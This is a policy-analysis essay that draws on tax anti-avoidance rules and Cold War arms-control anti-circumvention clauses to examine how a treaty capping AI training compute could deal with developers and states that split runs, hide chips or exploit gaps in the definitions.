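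3. Was the transaction abusive, in that it misused a provision or frustrated its purpose?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the tax authority works out the tax in whatever way is reasonable to deny the benefit. In most difficult cases, the hard question is whether the arrangement was abusive, because a taxpayer who plainly arranged something to save tax may still have done what Parliament meant to allow.

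The Supreme Court of Canada first considered the rule in *Canada Trustco* (2005). Canada Trustco, a financial company, had bought truck trailers for $120 million from an American business, which kept using them under a chain of leases. Loans and prepaid rent largely cancelled out, so Canada Trustco took little risk, but as the owner it could deduct the trailers' cost from its other leasing income. The court found no abuse because Parliament had based the deduction on what an owner paid, and the judges would not add a requirement that the owner also bear real economic risk. They held that the government must show abuse and that the taxpayer gets the benefit of any doubt.

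*Canada Trustco* made the rule fairly predictable, but could still allow arrangements with very little economic substance. The Supreme Court of Canada was stricter in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023). The court's plain-language *Case in Brief* (2023) describes the company, then called Forbes Medi-Tech, as a struggling drug research and food additives business. It had about $90 million of unused losses and other tax deductions, but too little income to use them against.

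Canadian law lets a company carry past losses forward. To stop people from trading in loss-making companies, it cancels the losses if someone acquires control of the company and the old business ends. Courts had interpreted "control" as owning enough shares to elect a majority of the board. Matco, a venture capital firm, avoided buying that many voting shares and instead obtained its power through a contract that barred the company from doing almost anything without Matco's consent. Matco then found a new business for the company, which raised money from the public, invested it in high-yield debt and set the old losses against the profits.

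Nobody had acquired control under the legal test, but seven of the eight judges found abuse. They distinguished the reason for a provision from the means Parliament chose to carry it out. The control test was a convenient, clear test that gave certainty to the many companies with no interest in avoiding tax. The reason behind it was to stop new owners from using an old company's losses to shelter an unrelated business from tax, which is what Matco had achieved.

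The judgment shows that a court can apply a general rule to conduct just below a precise threshold without changing the threshold for everyone. This makes it a useful precedent for a compute cap, because 10^24 FLOP is also a precise threshold that stands in for something else.

Justice Suzanne Côté dissented, arguing that Parliament knew people could control a company by contract and still chose a test based on shares. In her view, using a gap that drafters left open and could easily foresee should not count as abuse. An AI developer could make much the same argument about inference, since the drafters of a treaty that counts only training compute presumably know that systems can also gain ability from computation at the time of use.

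Canada's Parliament changed the rule in 2024, in the government's favour. Under the earlier text, a transaction escaped the rule if the taxpayer had arranged it "primarily for bona fide purposes" other than the tax benefit. Now a transaction can fall under the rule if the tax benefit was one of its main purposes. A serious lack of economic substance also now tends to indicate abuse, which partly reverses *Canada Trustco*. Signs that a transaction lacks substance include the taxpayer's prospects of profit and loss staying the same, for example because money moves in a circle, and an expected tax benefit that exceeds the expected non-tax return.

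The amendments added a penalty of 25% of the extra tax, but only for transactions that the taxpayer did not report under the disclosure rules. The penalty does not apply to people who reasonably relied on published guidance or court decisions about an almost identical transaction.

The latest appeal rulings concern transactions from before these changes, and their outcomes differed. In the Federal Court of Appeal's *His Majesty the King v. Quebecor Inc* (2025), the tax authority lost its challenge to a complex series of transactions within a corporate group. According to an article on Mondaq, the lesson is that the GAAR is not a licence to infer "limits Parliament did not enact".

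Three months later, the authority won *His Majesty the King v. DAC Investment Holdings Inc* (2026) in the Federal Court of Appeal. Canada taxes the investment income of Canadian-controlled private companies more heavily, so that people can't defer tax by holding investments through them. A company must be incorporated in Canada to be in that category. DAC moved its incorporation to the British Virgin Islands in April 2015 and sold its shares in another business two weeks later, for a gain of about $2.36 million. DAC was still managed from Ontario.

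The Tax Court thought that DAC had simply moved from one tax regime to another, as Parliament allowed. The Federal Court of Appeal found that, apart from the tax benefits, the move was "virtually inconsequential". The judges reasoned that the tax would in practice be optional if companies could leave the category so easily. The docket for *DAC Investment Holdings Inc. v. His Majesty the King* (2026) shows that DAC asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal in April 2026.

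A developer might similarly rename the last stage of a training run "calibration" and leave it out of the count. The reasoning in *DAC* would cover this, because the new label doesn't change the work.

### Britain's panel and the rule inside tax treaties

The United Kingdom adopted a narrower rule in 2013. An arrangement is abusive only if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the tax provisions concerned. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. The tax authority, HMRC, has to show that nobody could reasonably think the arrangement was reasonable, which is harder than persuading a judge that it was unreasonable.

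HMRC must also consult an independent advisory panel of people with tax and business experience before it applies the rule. The panel's opinion does not bind HMRC, but a court must take it into account. The panel has sided with HMRC in nearly all its published opinions, though HMRC chooses which arrangements to refer and has little reason to pick doubtful ones. Since 2016, taxpayers who lose can also face a penalty of 60% of the disputed tax.

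The double reasonableness test gives ordinary businesses a wide margin of safety, but it also protects schemes that some respectable advisers would defend. A treaty that adopted it would probably stop very little besides the divided run. The panel is perhaps more useful, since it gives independent specialists a chance to stop a weak accusation before it becomes a formal dispute.

Tax treaties between states also contain a general anti-avoidance rule. Countries sign bilateral tax treaties so that two governments don't tax the same income twice, but investors sometimes route money through a third country just to use its treaty, a practice called treaty shopping. The multilateral convention that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sponsored in 2017 amended many of these treaties at once. Nearly all the governments that joined accepted its general anti-avoidance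 rule, the principal purpose test, although the United States never signed.

The test denies a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement, unless granting it would fit the object and purpose of the treaty provisions. The authority thus needs only a reasonable conclusion about purpose, and the taxpayer must then show that the benefit was legitimate. This is considerably easier for governments than the rule in *Canada Trustco*, which required the government to prove abuse.

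A Canadian case shows why governments wanted an express clause. Torys' *Treaty shopping* (2020) reports that in *Alta Energy* the Federal Court of Appeal held that Canada's domestic general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) did not stop a Luxembourg company from claiming a treaty exemption when it sold shares that drew their value from resource properties in Alberta. The Supreme Court agreed in 2021, by six votes to three. When Canada negotiated the treaty, it knew that investors used Luxembourg in this way, and the majority would not use the GAAR to add a restriction that the two governments had left out. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect similar reasoning if they leave out an anti-circumvention clause and hope that a court will imply one.

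The principal purpose test is an encouraging precedent because so many governments accepted a broad standard in a treaty. But a national tax authority applies it to private taxpayers in national courts, so it does not require one government to judge another.

### What general rules achieve

It is hard to tell how much avoidance these rules prevent, because a scheme that an adviser talks a client out of leaves no record. Comparing avoidance before and after a GAAR would not isolate the rule's effect either, since governments often change penalties at the same time, as the United States did in 2010 and Canada did in 2024. Any fall in avoidance could come from the wording of the rule, the penalty or tougher audits.

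The Supreme Court of Canada decided six cases under the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) from 2005 to 2023, and the government won four. This suggests that the rule constrains taxpayers without giving the government unlimited power, but the sample is tiny and includes only disputes that both sides thought worth fighting to the end. It leaves out taxpayers who settled and those who never attempted avoidance.

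The evidence on audits is better. Jeffrey Hoopes, Devan Mescall and Jeffrey Pittman (2012) studied how the tax paid by large samples of American public companies changed with their chance of an audit. They estimated that raising this chance from 19% to 37% increases a company's effective tax rate by nearly two percentage points, or about 7% of its tax bill. So enforcement matters a good deal even when the law's wording stays the same, and the effect of a general clause in an AI treaty would probably depend heavily on inspections.

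General rules do seem useful until lawmakers pass specific ones. After the transactions in *Deans Knight*, Parliament added a specific rule against that kind of planning, according to the accounting firm EY. It also changed the law from 2022 to address planning like DAC's. In both cases, the general rule covered taxpayers who had acted before the specific rule existed. A compute treaty would also need a general rule, because negotiators might take years to agree on an amendment while developers were already using the loophole.

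### Weisbach's case for standards, and the reply

David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known argument for general rules of this kind in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Lawyers usually prefer precise rules for common conduct because many people can follow them at little expense. A precise rule produces the wrong result in some unusual cases, but these matter little as long as they stay rare.

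Weisbach argues that when a tax rule treats an unusual transaction too generously, people carry out that transaction on purpose, and the rare mistake becomes common. The legislature then adds another rule, which has unusual cases of its own, and the code grows longer without becoming much harder to exploit. A standard can be simpler because it lets a judge deal with unusual cases without showing taxpayers in advance how to exploit them safely. A US congressional report quoted by the Tenth Circuit similarly says that rules alone "cannot efficiently prescribe the appropriate outcome of every conceivable transaction".

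The argument applies well to a compute cap. Before a treaty, hardly anyone would train one model as two projects in two countries just to make each look smaller, so drafters might dismiss the possibility as too strange to mention. But the treaty would give everyone with a project slightly over the cap a reason to do it.

Critics reply that standards also burden people who are not trying to get around the law. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* points out that many innocent economic decisions are partly motivated by tax. If every such decision can be challenged, companies must pay for advice on ordinary business and may drop harmless plans. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) complains that the *Liberty Global* ruling gives no useful guidance on when the doctrine applies.

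Recent Canadian cases support the complaint about predictability. In both *Deans Knight* and *DAC*, the Tax Court found no abuse and the Federal Court of Appeal found abuse. Blakes' *The First Five FCA Tax Decisions of 2026* (2026) cites the appeal judges' rejection of a specialist judge's 57-page analysis in *DAC* as evidence of "inherent uncertainty" in such litigation. If judges working from agreed facts reach opposite conclusions, a company can't be very confident about how a court would treat its own plans.

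Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends on who would face the uncertainty. Weisbach's argument is most persuasive where few legitimate activities resemble the avoidance, as when a developer splits a training run to keep each part under a cap. It is less persuasive for work on more efficient training, because nearly every developer does such work and a rule that put all of it in doubt would do great harm.

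### The tax test on the four cases

A treaty could adapt Canada's questions quite easily. The benefit would be avoiding the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. An arrangement would count as avoidance if staying outside the ban was one of its main purposes, and it would be abusive if its result frustrated the reason for the ban.

The divided run fails this test. The only reason to divide it was the cap, and the managers end up with a model that took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty bans. It also fails the American test, because the division does nothing to improve the developer's position apart from avoiding the cap, and the British test, because no reasonable person could defend it. The remedy is to treat the two halves as one run.

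Managers who expected an inspection would prepare a better story, and might say that privacy law kept half of the data in one country. If true, this might count as a substantial purpose under the American test, but the division would still have to change the developer's position meaningfully. The 2024 Canadian wording covers mixed motives more easily, because staying under the cap need only be one of the main purposes.

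Drafters could also stop the simplest kind of splitting with a specific rule. Canadian banks must report international electronic transfers of $10,000 or more. Under the Government of Canada's rule on split payments, smaller transfers within 24 hours count as one if they add up to $10,000 and the bank's employee knows that they are for the same client. Two such transfers of $9,000 on the same afternoon are therefore reportable, much as two runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP would be if the treaty added together all runs for one project. A general clause is useful against evasion that the Canadian rule misses, such as waiting 25 hours between transfers.

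The efficient run passes because the company has a commercial reason to save compute. At rough 2024 prices, the run costs about $560,000, while training with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $3.5 million, so the company would save over $2.9 million even if no treaty existed. The company also did what it declared, and inspectors have no hidden larger run to reconstruct. Tax-style rules therefore seem to catch artificial arrangements but not real technical progress.

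That conclusion is less secure once developers have been under a cap for some years. They can't gain capability by using more compute, so they will invest in efficiency partly because of the cap. An efficient run may then have two main purposes, saving money and staying legal. It would still pass the American test, because the saving is real and substantial. Under Canada's current wording, it could count as an avoidance arrangement and would then be legal only if it wasn't abusive.

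The answer would then depend on how a court described the reason for the cap. The efficient run respects the cap if its purpose is to limit the computation that goes into any one system, but defeats it if the purpose is to prevent systems more capable than 10^24 FLOP could produce when the treaty began. A court that followed *Deans Knight* would lean towards the second reading, because the judges in that case insisted on looking beyond the test itself to the harm that Parliament wanted to prevent. The general clause would then become a capability backstop without an agreed way of measuring capability.

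*Quebecor* supports the opposite reading, and so does the design of the MIRI draft, which allows its technical body to lower the cap as methods improve. Parties that planned to deal with efficiency gains by lowering the cap presumably did not regard every efficient run as abuse in the meantime. This seems the better reading, but drafters should state it in the treaty text.

Some projects would combine real progress with an artificial reduction in the compute that the cap counts. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to run an old model that writes high-quality training text, then trains a new model on that text with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Better data is a real improvement, and developers already use such text for ordinary reasons. But much of the work has moved from training, which the cap counts, to inference, which it does not. A tax judge would ask whether the developer would have done the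 same without the cap. It might have done some of it.

The system assembled from existing models raises a similar problem. If its developer chose the method because it works well, there is no avoidance. If the developer chose it mainly because it involves no training, the purpose is suspect, but the method is still real, and the developer could repeat Côté's argument that the drafters left the gap knowingly. The medical model is a much simpler case because the hospital supplier arranged nothing to get round the cap. An anti-avoidance rule would therefore not apply to it, however dangerous the model may be.

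| Case | American test | British test | Canadian test since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided run | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Divided run with a genuine secondary reason | Caught unless the division has a real effect of its own | Probably escapes | Probably caught |
| Efficient run, to save money | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Efficient run, partly because of the cap | Escapes | Escapes | Depends on the stated reason for the cap |
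| Different method | Probably escapes | Probably escapes | Depends on motive and on whether the gap was deliberate |
| Surprise | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |

A broader purpose test helps inspectors when a developer has a half-plausible excuse for dividing a training run, but it also puts developers at risk when they find more efficient ways to train. A drafter could keep the broad test and protect efficient developers by stating that a real reduction in the compute needed is not abuse.

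### What the rule relies on at home

Tax authorities do not apply these tests with the wording alone. They rely on institutions that a national legal system already has:

- Courts settle what a provision is for, and higher courts correct them. Without a final decision, the disagreement over DAC's move would have remained one opinion against another.
- Compulsory disclosure brings schemes to light. Canada's 25% penalty and the higher American rate both fall on people who kept quiet, so a taxpayer with a doubtful plan has a reason to report it. On DAC's extra tax of $239,219, the Canadian penalty would have come to about $59,800.
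- Auditors can obtain the records behind a transaction, and litigation can force out more. Liberty Global made its damaging admissions in answer to formal requests from the government.
- Advance rulings let a business ask about a plan before carrying it out, which reduces the cost of a vague rule for honest taxpayers.
- The taxpayer is subject to the authority, which can recalculate the tax, charge interest and collect the debt without the taxpayer's consent.

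Even with tax authorities and courts to apply a GAAR, enforcement is slow. DAC sold its shares in 2015, the authority reassessed it in 2020, and the appeal court ruled in 2026. Interest can make up for much of the delay when the dispute is about money, but over eleven years a model from a divided training run could be copied, sold and built into other systems. States have few comparable institutions for judging one another, so an AI treaty that borrowed the wording of a GAAR would still have to create most of the institutions needed to apply it.

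## Anti-circumvention clauses between states

States that disagree about a treaty start from the general law of treaties, most of which is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states even if they haven't signed a treaty.

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith. Article 31 requires them to interpret its words in good faith, by their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. A laboratory uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train one model without a break, and its government reports each week of training as a separate run. Nobody could interpret "training run" that way in good faith, so the government would breach the cap even without an anti-circumvention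 clause.

The divided run is a harder case because each half has its own site and declaration, and so is a training run in the ordinary sense. The purpose of the cap favours adding the halves together, but a treaty's purpose mainly helps interpreters choose between meanings that its words allow. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in 1988 that good faith does not create an obligation where none would otherwise exist. The managers' governments could argue that they had performed every obligation in the text, and that the text contained no duty to add runs together.

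An express anti-circumvention clause supplies the missing obligation not to circumvent the treaty. The accusing state can cite an article that the other state has breached, and whoever hears the dispute can apply it. The clause also weakens the argument, familiar from Canadian tax cases, that drafters who left an obvious gap must have intended it. How much else the clause adds depends on its wording and on who interprets it.

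### SALT II and the allies' cruise missiles

The most direct precedent is Article XII of SALT II, the 1979 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, each party undertakes not to circumvent the treaty's provisions "through any other state or states, or in any other manner".

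SALT II's article on circumvention grew out of a disagreement about allies. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had banned the United States and the Soviet Union from passing missile defences to other states. FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) records that the American delegation denied that this ban set any precedent for offensive weapons. By November 1975, the draft of SALT II had separate articles on circumvention and on transfers. An American paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* proposed deleting both articles and postponing the issue. The final treaty kept only the article on circumvention.

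European governments wanted American cruise missiles, or the technology to build their own, and feared that this article would bring back the transfer ban in another form. According to *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979), a paper by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the Soviet Union reportedly held that passing on such technology in any form would be circumvention. The United States denied this. Defense Secretary Harold Brown had assured NATO ministers in December 1977 that the United States had made no commitment to withhold technology from them.

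The US and Soviet governments could both sign Article XII because they did not have to agree on what it meant. After the signing, the US government told its allies that the article only made explicit a duty that every party to a treaty already has. The Soviet government reportedly took it to include much of the transfer ban that the negotiators had dropped.

One choice of words in the signed text favoured the American reading. The text prohibits circumventing the *provisions* of the agreements, whereas Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator and a leading critic of the treaty, described the clause in January 1979 as a promise not to circumvent their *purposes*. Nitze may have been paraphrasing loosely, but the difference would matter for a compute cap. A company that makes an efficient training run arguably defeats the cap's purpose, though it is harder to say which provision it has circumvented.

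Nobody ever had to rule on Article XII, because SALT II never entered into force. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe the treaty anyway. According to a history published by FAS, each also had a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it made clear it would not join. President Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations in 1984 and 1985, and abandoned the treaty's limits as a basis for American policy in May 1986. Article XII shows that two rivals could accept a general clause, but not that such a clause works.

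SALT II relied on specific rules to prevent the evasions that its negotiators could foresee. The treaty limited launchers for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, but satellites can't count the warheads inside a closed missile. So if either country had tested a type of missile with several such warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several, even if the country claimed that a particular one carried only one.

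An AI treaty could use a similar counting rule for divided training runs. Any two runs that share unpublished training code and data would count as one, whatever reason their managers gave for separating them. Inspectors would need to compare files but would not need to prove a motive. The rule would cover only unpublished code and data because many unrelated developers use the same public code.

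### Banning a capability in the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the nearest arms control precedent for a capability backstop. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each for defending against each other's strategic (long-range) ballistic missiles. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each, with at most 100 interceptor missiles. Both countries also had large defences against aircraft, which the treaty did not limit. Either country could have upgraded its anti-aircraft missiles to stop ballistic missiles too, and so built a national missile defence without deploying anything the treaty defined as an ABM system.

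Article VI of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was meant to prevent circumvention. It barred the parties from giving non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and from testing them "in an ABM mode", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service report *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. The testing ban covered conduct that the other side could watch, since American and Soviet satellites and radars could follow flight tests from outside each other's territory.

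The ABM Treaty did not define "strategic ballistic missile" or "tested in an ABM mode". In April 1972, the United States said it would consider an interceptor tested in an ABM mode if, for example, a country fired it at a target that flew like a strategic missile, or to an altitude that made no sense for shooting down aircraft. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on criteria in 1978 but kept them secret.

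American officials also used a rough numerical screen, named after the Pentagon research director John Foster. They reviewed a test more closely if it involved a target faster than 2 kilometres a second or an interception above 40 kilometres. Exceeding either figure did not by itself make a test illegal. This is a sensible way to use a number alongside a broad standard, because it helps officials find doubtful cases without settling whether they are legal.

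The capability line became a problem as ordinary missiles improved. In 1972, the parties counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By the 1990s, China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. If 1,400 kilometres was still the lower limit for a "strategic" missile, then Article VI restricted defences against regional missiles, which the treaty was never meant to cover. An equivalence clause tied to the models of one year could cause a similar problem, because the line would stay fixed while governments increasingly wanted the systems it restricted for ordinary reasons.

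The ban on testing would work badly for AI. Other states can detect a missile test from abroad, but a developer can test a model inside a data centre without anyone outside noticing. An AI treaty also needs developers such as the hospital supplier to test their models.

### Statement D and the 1985 reinterpretation

The ABM Treaty's negotiators also expected new kinds of missile defence, such as lasers. Under Agreed Statement D, if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, specific limits on them would be "subject to discussion" and agreement. The statement did not make clear what a country could do with such a system before the two sides agreed.

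The ABM Treaty's treatment of systems based on new principles became important after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included weapons in space, in 1983. In 1985, his administration adopted the "broad interpretation" of the treaty. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) explains that this interpretation allowed countries to develop and test such systems until they agreed on specific limits. Under the traditional narrow interpretation, the treaty already prohibited this, at least for systems in space or on other mobile platforms.

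Both readings had some support in the text. The treaty defined an ABM system as one to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Supporters of the broad reading argued that this list was part of the definition, so a laser fell outside it. They added that Statement D would be pointless if the treaty already covered new technology. Supporters of the narrow reading replied that the treaty defined a system by its purpose, and that "currently" showed the list was only an example. On their reading, Statement D still had a use because it dealt with new systems at the fixed land sites where the treaty allowed some deployment.

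The administration said it would keep its programme within the narrow reading for the time being, so it mainly gained the option to go beyond it later. Supporters wanted it to use that option. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the narrow reading was preventing scientists from building on their early successes.

The Soviet Union objected, but Podvig considers the US Senate's resistance decisive and thinks the Soviet Union would have had serious trouble holding the United States to the narrow reading without it. The Senate had approved the treaty in 1972 and did not want presidents to change the meaning of treaties without its consent. In 1988, it approved another arms treaty on the condition that the United States follow the understanding that the president and Senate shared at the time of approval. The Clinton administration confirmed the narrow reading in 1993.

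This is an awkward precedent for an AI treaty because the restraint came from a domestic institution defending its own powers. Few countries have a legislature that would do the same, and the Soviet Union did not.

Statement D also bears on the system assembled from existing models without training. The notes to the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies acknowledge that the treaty "would likely need to be updated" if a new approach to AI emerged. The draft bans ASI "by any means", but it would benefit from a default rule for systems below that level. Keeping new methods banned until the parties agree gives a country that dislikes the ban a reason to negotiate, whereas keeping them legal lets whoever is ahead benefit from delay.

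### A radar in Siberia

The treaty's more precise rules also led to disputes. Article VI required new early warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, because a radar deep inland could help guide a national missile defence. In 1983, the United States accused the Soviet Union of building such a radar inland, near Krasnoyarsk in the middle of Siberia. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose that a separate agreed statement exempted from the limits on large radars.

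The rule about location made the radar's violation easy to find, but the exemption based on purpose helped the Soviet Union deny it for six years by citing the radar's stated purpose, and neither side could obtain a ruling. The instructions for American negotiators at the treaty's third five-year review, reproduced in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, still listed dismantling the radar as a main objective. The Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that it violated the treaty.

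### From a capability to speeds and ranges

The next dispute concerned theatre missile defences, which protect troops or a region against shorter-range missiles. In 1993, the Pentagon concluded that testing THAAD, a new American system, would violate the ABM Treaty as the government then understood it. The United States asked Russia to agree on a line between theatre defences and ABM systems.

The United States wanted a system to count as an ABM system only if it had *demonstrated* the ability to hit a strategic missile, defined as one faster than 5 kilometres a second. Reportedly, the Chinese regional missile reached about that speed, and modern strategic missiles reached at least 7 kilometres a second. Russia answered that an interceptor could have the ability without demonstrating it, and proposed limiting the interceptor's own speed. It also wanted limits on radars and on how many systems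 a country could deploy.

After almost four years, the parties signed separate rules for slow and fast interceptors. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Text | Interceptor speed | Test targets | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American proposal | No limit | Up to 5 km/s | Each state, from its tests |
| Russian reply | Up to 3 km/s | Up to 3 km/s and 3,500 km | Each state, but more systems would count as ABM |
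| 1997 rule for slower interceptors | Up to 3 km/s | Up to 5 km/s and 3,500 km | Nobody needs to, because the system is automatically lawful |
| 1997 rule for faster interceptors | Above 3 km/s, but not based in space | Up to 5 km/s and 3,500 km | Each state for itself |

The rule for slower interceptors is a safe harbour. THAAD's interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometres a second, so the speed limit was just above that of an existing American programme. Negotiators of an AI treaty would be similarly tempted to set a capability threshold just above the best models of their own countries' companies.

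The numerical limits settled much less for faster interceptors, the main source of disagreement. A system could meet every limit and still breach Article VI, and each country would continue to judge for itself whether a system did. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) committed the parties to prevent "circumvention" of the treaty and to avoid any "realistic threat" to each other's nuclear forces. The statement's only remedy for doubts about a system was to discuss them in the Commission, the parties' forum for compliance questions, which could not overrule either side.

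Both countries benefited from the ambiguity. In January 1995, while the talks were stuck, the United States declared THAAD lawful, reversing its earlier assessment, and tested it that April. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had kept air defences and radars in what Podvig calls "gray" areas of the treaty, and answered American accusations with its own.

The ambiguity also caused problems, because a vague clause restrains a cautious government more than a bold one. Podvig argues that Russia could have filed a formal complaint about the THAAD test if it had not been negotiating over whether such tests were legal. Instead, it could only accuse the United States of "ungentlemanly behavior". In Congress, critics of the 1997 texts feared that American officials would hold back lawful programmes to avoid long arguments with Russia.

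The 1997 texts never took effect, and the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, but the dispute over demonstrated ability still matters for AI. If a treaty counts only abilities a developer has demonstrated, the hospital supplier can keep its model lawful by never testing it outside medicine. Russia could not make the United States fire a THAAD interceptor at a strategic missile, but inspectors with access to a model can run the missing test themselves. An AI treaty therefore need not depend on what the developer chose to demonstrate.

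### MIRI's rules against hiding chips

The MIRI draft contains no general anti-circumvention clause, but Article V sets detailed rules for chips. In the website version, countries must place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared and monitored facility. A cluster is any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, if the chips are in one place, have fast enough connections, or are networked to work on the same task. Smaller groups can stay unmonitored if nobody combines them into a cluster, rotates them between sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training.

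Countries also may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign" chips to avoid declaring them. Broken chips count as working until the agency certifies their destruction. The table compares these rules with a general clause worded like Article XII of SALT II.

| Arrangement | Under MIRI's specific rules | What a general clause would add |
|---|---|---|
| Someone splits a 24-chip cluster between two towns to avoid monitoring | Banned | Little |
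| Someone moves chips ahead of the inspectors | Banned | Little |
| A government lists working chips as broken | The chips still count | Nothing |
| Small groups in several towns train one model over a network | They count as one cluster | Nothing |
| The same groups exchange their results by courier | Unclear, since they may not be a network | Probably a ban |
| A company builds a huge cluster from chips made with technology older than 28 nanometres | Outside the definition of AI chips | Perhaps a ban, but the drafters chose that line |
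| A country outside the treaty trains a model and gives it to a party | Not covered by Article V | A ban, through the words "any other state" |

The specific rules are clearly better for the evasions that the drafters foresaw. An inspector can prove a breach with serial numbers, cables and delivery records, and an honest owner of 12 chips knows what to avoid. The definition of a cluster is especially useful because it covers chips that work together even if they have never been in the same building.

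The rule against splitting should clarify whether motive matters. It forbids splitting chips "to evade this requirement" or "to cause" a cluster to fall outside the definition. A company that closes an office and sells half of its 24 chips has done the latter, but it may not have meant to avoid monitoring. A test based on motive would clear that company but let a dishonest one give the same explanation, while a test based on the result would require permission for an ordinary sale. The easiest solution seems to be for the agency to ask about the sale in advance, since the draft already requires 14 days' notice before anyone transfers AI chips.

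The courier case shows how much overlapping specific rules can prevent. At roughly 5 × 10^14 FLOP a second per chip, a group of 12 H100s performs about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Eight such groups could together perform 1.5 × 10^24, well over the cap. But each group's run would exceed 10^22 FLOP, so that group's government would have to report it. To avoid reporting as well, the project would have to divide its work into about 150 runs of under three weeks each, which would probably produce a much worse model. A general clause would be useful here mainly if someone found a good way to combine many small runs.

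Article V does not cover a divided training run, because both halves can take place in declared facilities, on monitored chips whose serial numbers are all properly recorded. This gap is the strongest argument for adding a general clause, because the drafters thought carefully about evasion and still missed an obvious method.

A government could also argue that by listing specific kinds of evasion, the drafters permitted the rest. If the treaty has both a general clause and specific rules, the general clause should come first and introduce the rules with words such as "including but not limited to".

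### Who decides whether there was one project

Suppose the two halves of the divided run take place in different states, and both governments insist the projects are independent. They say the companies happened to buy data from the same supplier and hire some of the same engineers. A general clause forbids circumvention, but someone still has to decide whether there was one project or two. With a thousand H100s at each site, they would have about three weeks to decide before both halves finish.

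#### Each state for itself

Under the ABM Treaty, each party judged compliance for itself and then argued with the other. Here, the two host states would judge themselves compliant. A third state with good intelligence might disagree, but it could only protest, threaten to withdraw or reduce its own compliance. Letting parties judge for themselves does avoid giving power to an institution that governments distrust, which is probably why the United States and the Soviet Union accepted it.

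Self-judgment is more dangerous in the website draft, because Article XII lets a single state with "credible evidence" take "Protective Actions" against an ASI project, which can include cyberattacks or airstrikes on data centres. These actions are supposed to be a last resort, but the council reviews them only afterwards. If the accuser counts the two halves as one unauthorised run of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the draft's presumption that such a run aims at superintelligence applies. A dispute over whether to count two training runs as one could therefore give a state a legal justification for bombing. A vague clause should not trigger this power unless someone other than the accuser has confirmed the breach.

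#### An executive council

The draft's 15-member council can hear disputes under Article XI, whose procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If a majority of the council approves a challenge inspection, the host must give access within 24 hours. If someone complains in the first week, inspectors could therefore reach both sites before the runs finish.

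The draft does not require accused states to abstain. If both hosts sit on the council and everyone votes, the accuser needs 8 votes from the other 13 members. Some of these governments will vote according to their alliances. The version by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China each a veto, so nobody could make a finding if those two countries hosted the halves.

A council has the political weight to impose consequences. It can demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. The draft's examples omit the most useful remedies here, which would be deleting the merged model or keeping the halves apart.

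#### A technical secretariat

The agency's expert staff would be best placed to determine whether the two runs were independent, because they can compare the runs' code, data and checkpoints. Developers usually start training from random parameters, but models that someone plans to merge often need the same starting parameters. If two supposedly independent companies began with identical unpublished parameters, this would be very unlikely to be a coincidence.

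Other governments can't see this evidence at first, because the draft forbids the agency from sharing information about declared runs until it determines that a run violates the treaty. The agency must then show all parties enough to judge. This protects trade secrets, but states must trust the staff when the accusation is most controversial. The two hosts would presumably say that the staff had misunderstood the code or were biased.

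The head of the secretariat could avoid deciding whether the two halves are a common project by using the emergency power to lower the cap to 8 × 10^23 for thirty days. Both halves would then exceed the cap, and thirty days is longer than the runs would take. But the lower cap would also stop every innocent developer with a run between the new cap and the old one.

Dividing the work between the staff and the council would be better. The staff could make a formal finding of fact, for example that the runs share code, data and starting parameters. Under a counting rule like that of SALT II, the runs would then count as one and have to pause. The council would decide on penalties, and could overturn the finding only by a large majority. This resembles the voting rule for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

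#### A court

The draft's commentary notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages parties to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the draft gives no court a role. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so an AI treaty would have to include their consent for the court to hear disputes involving them.

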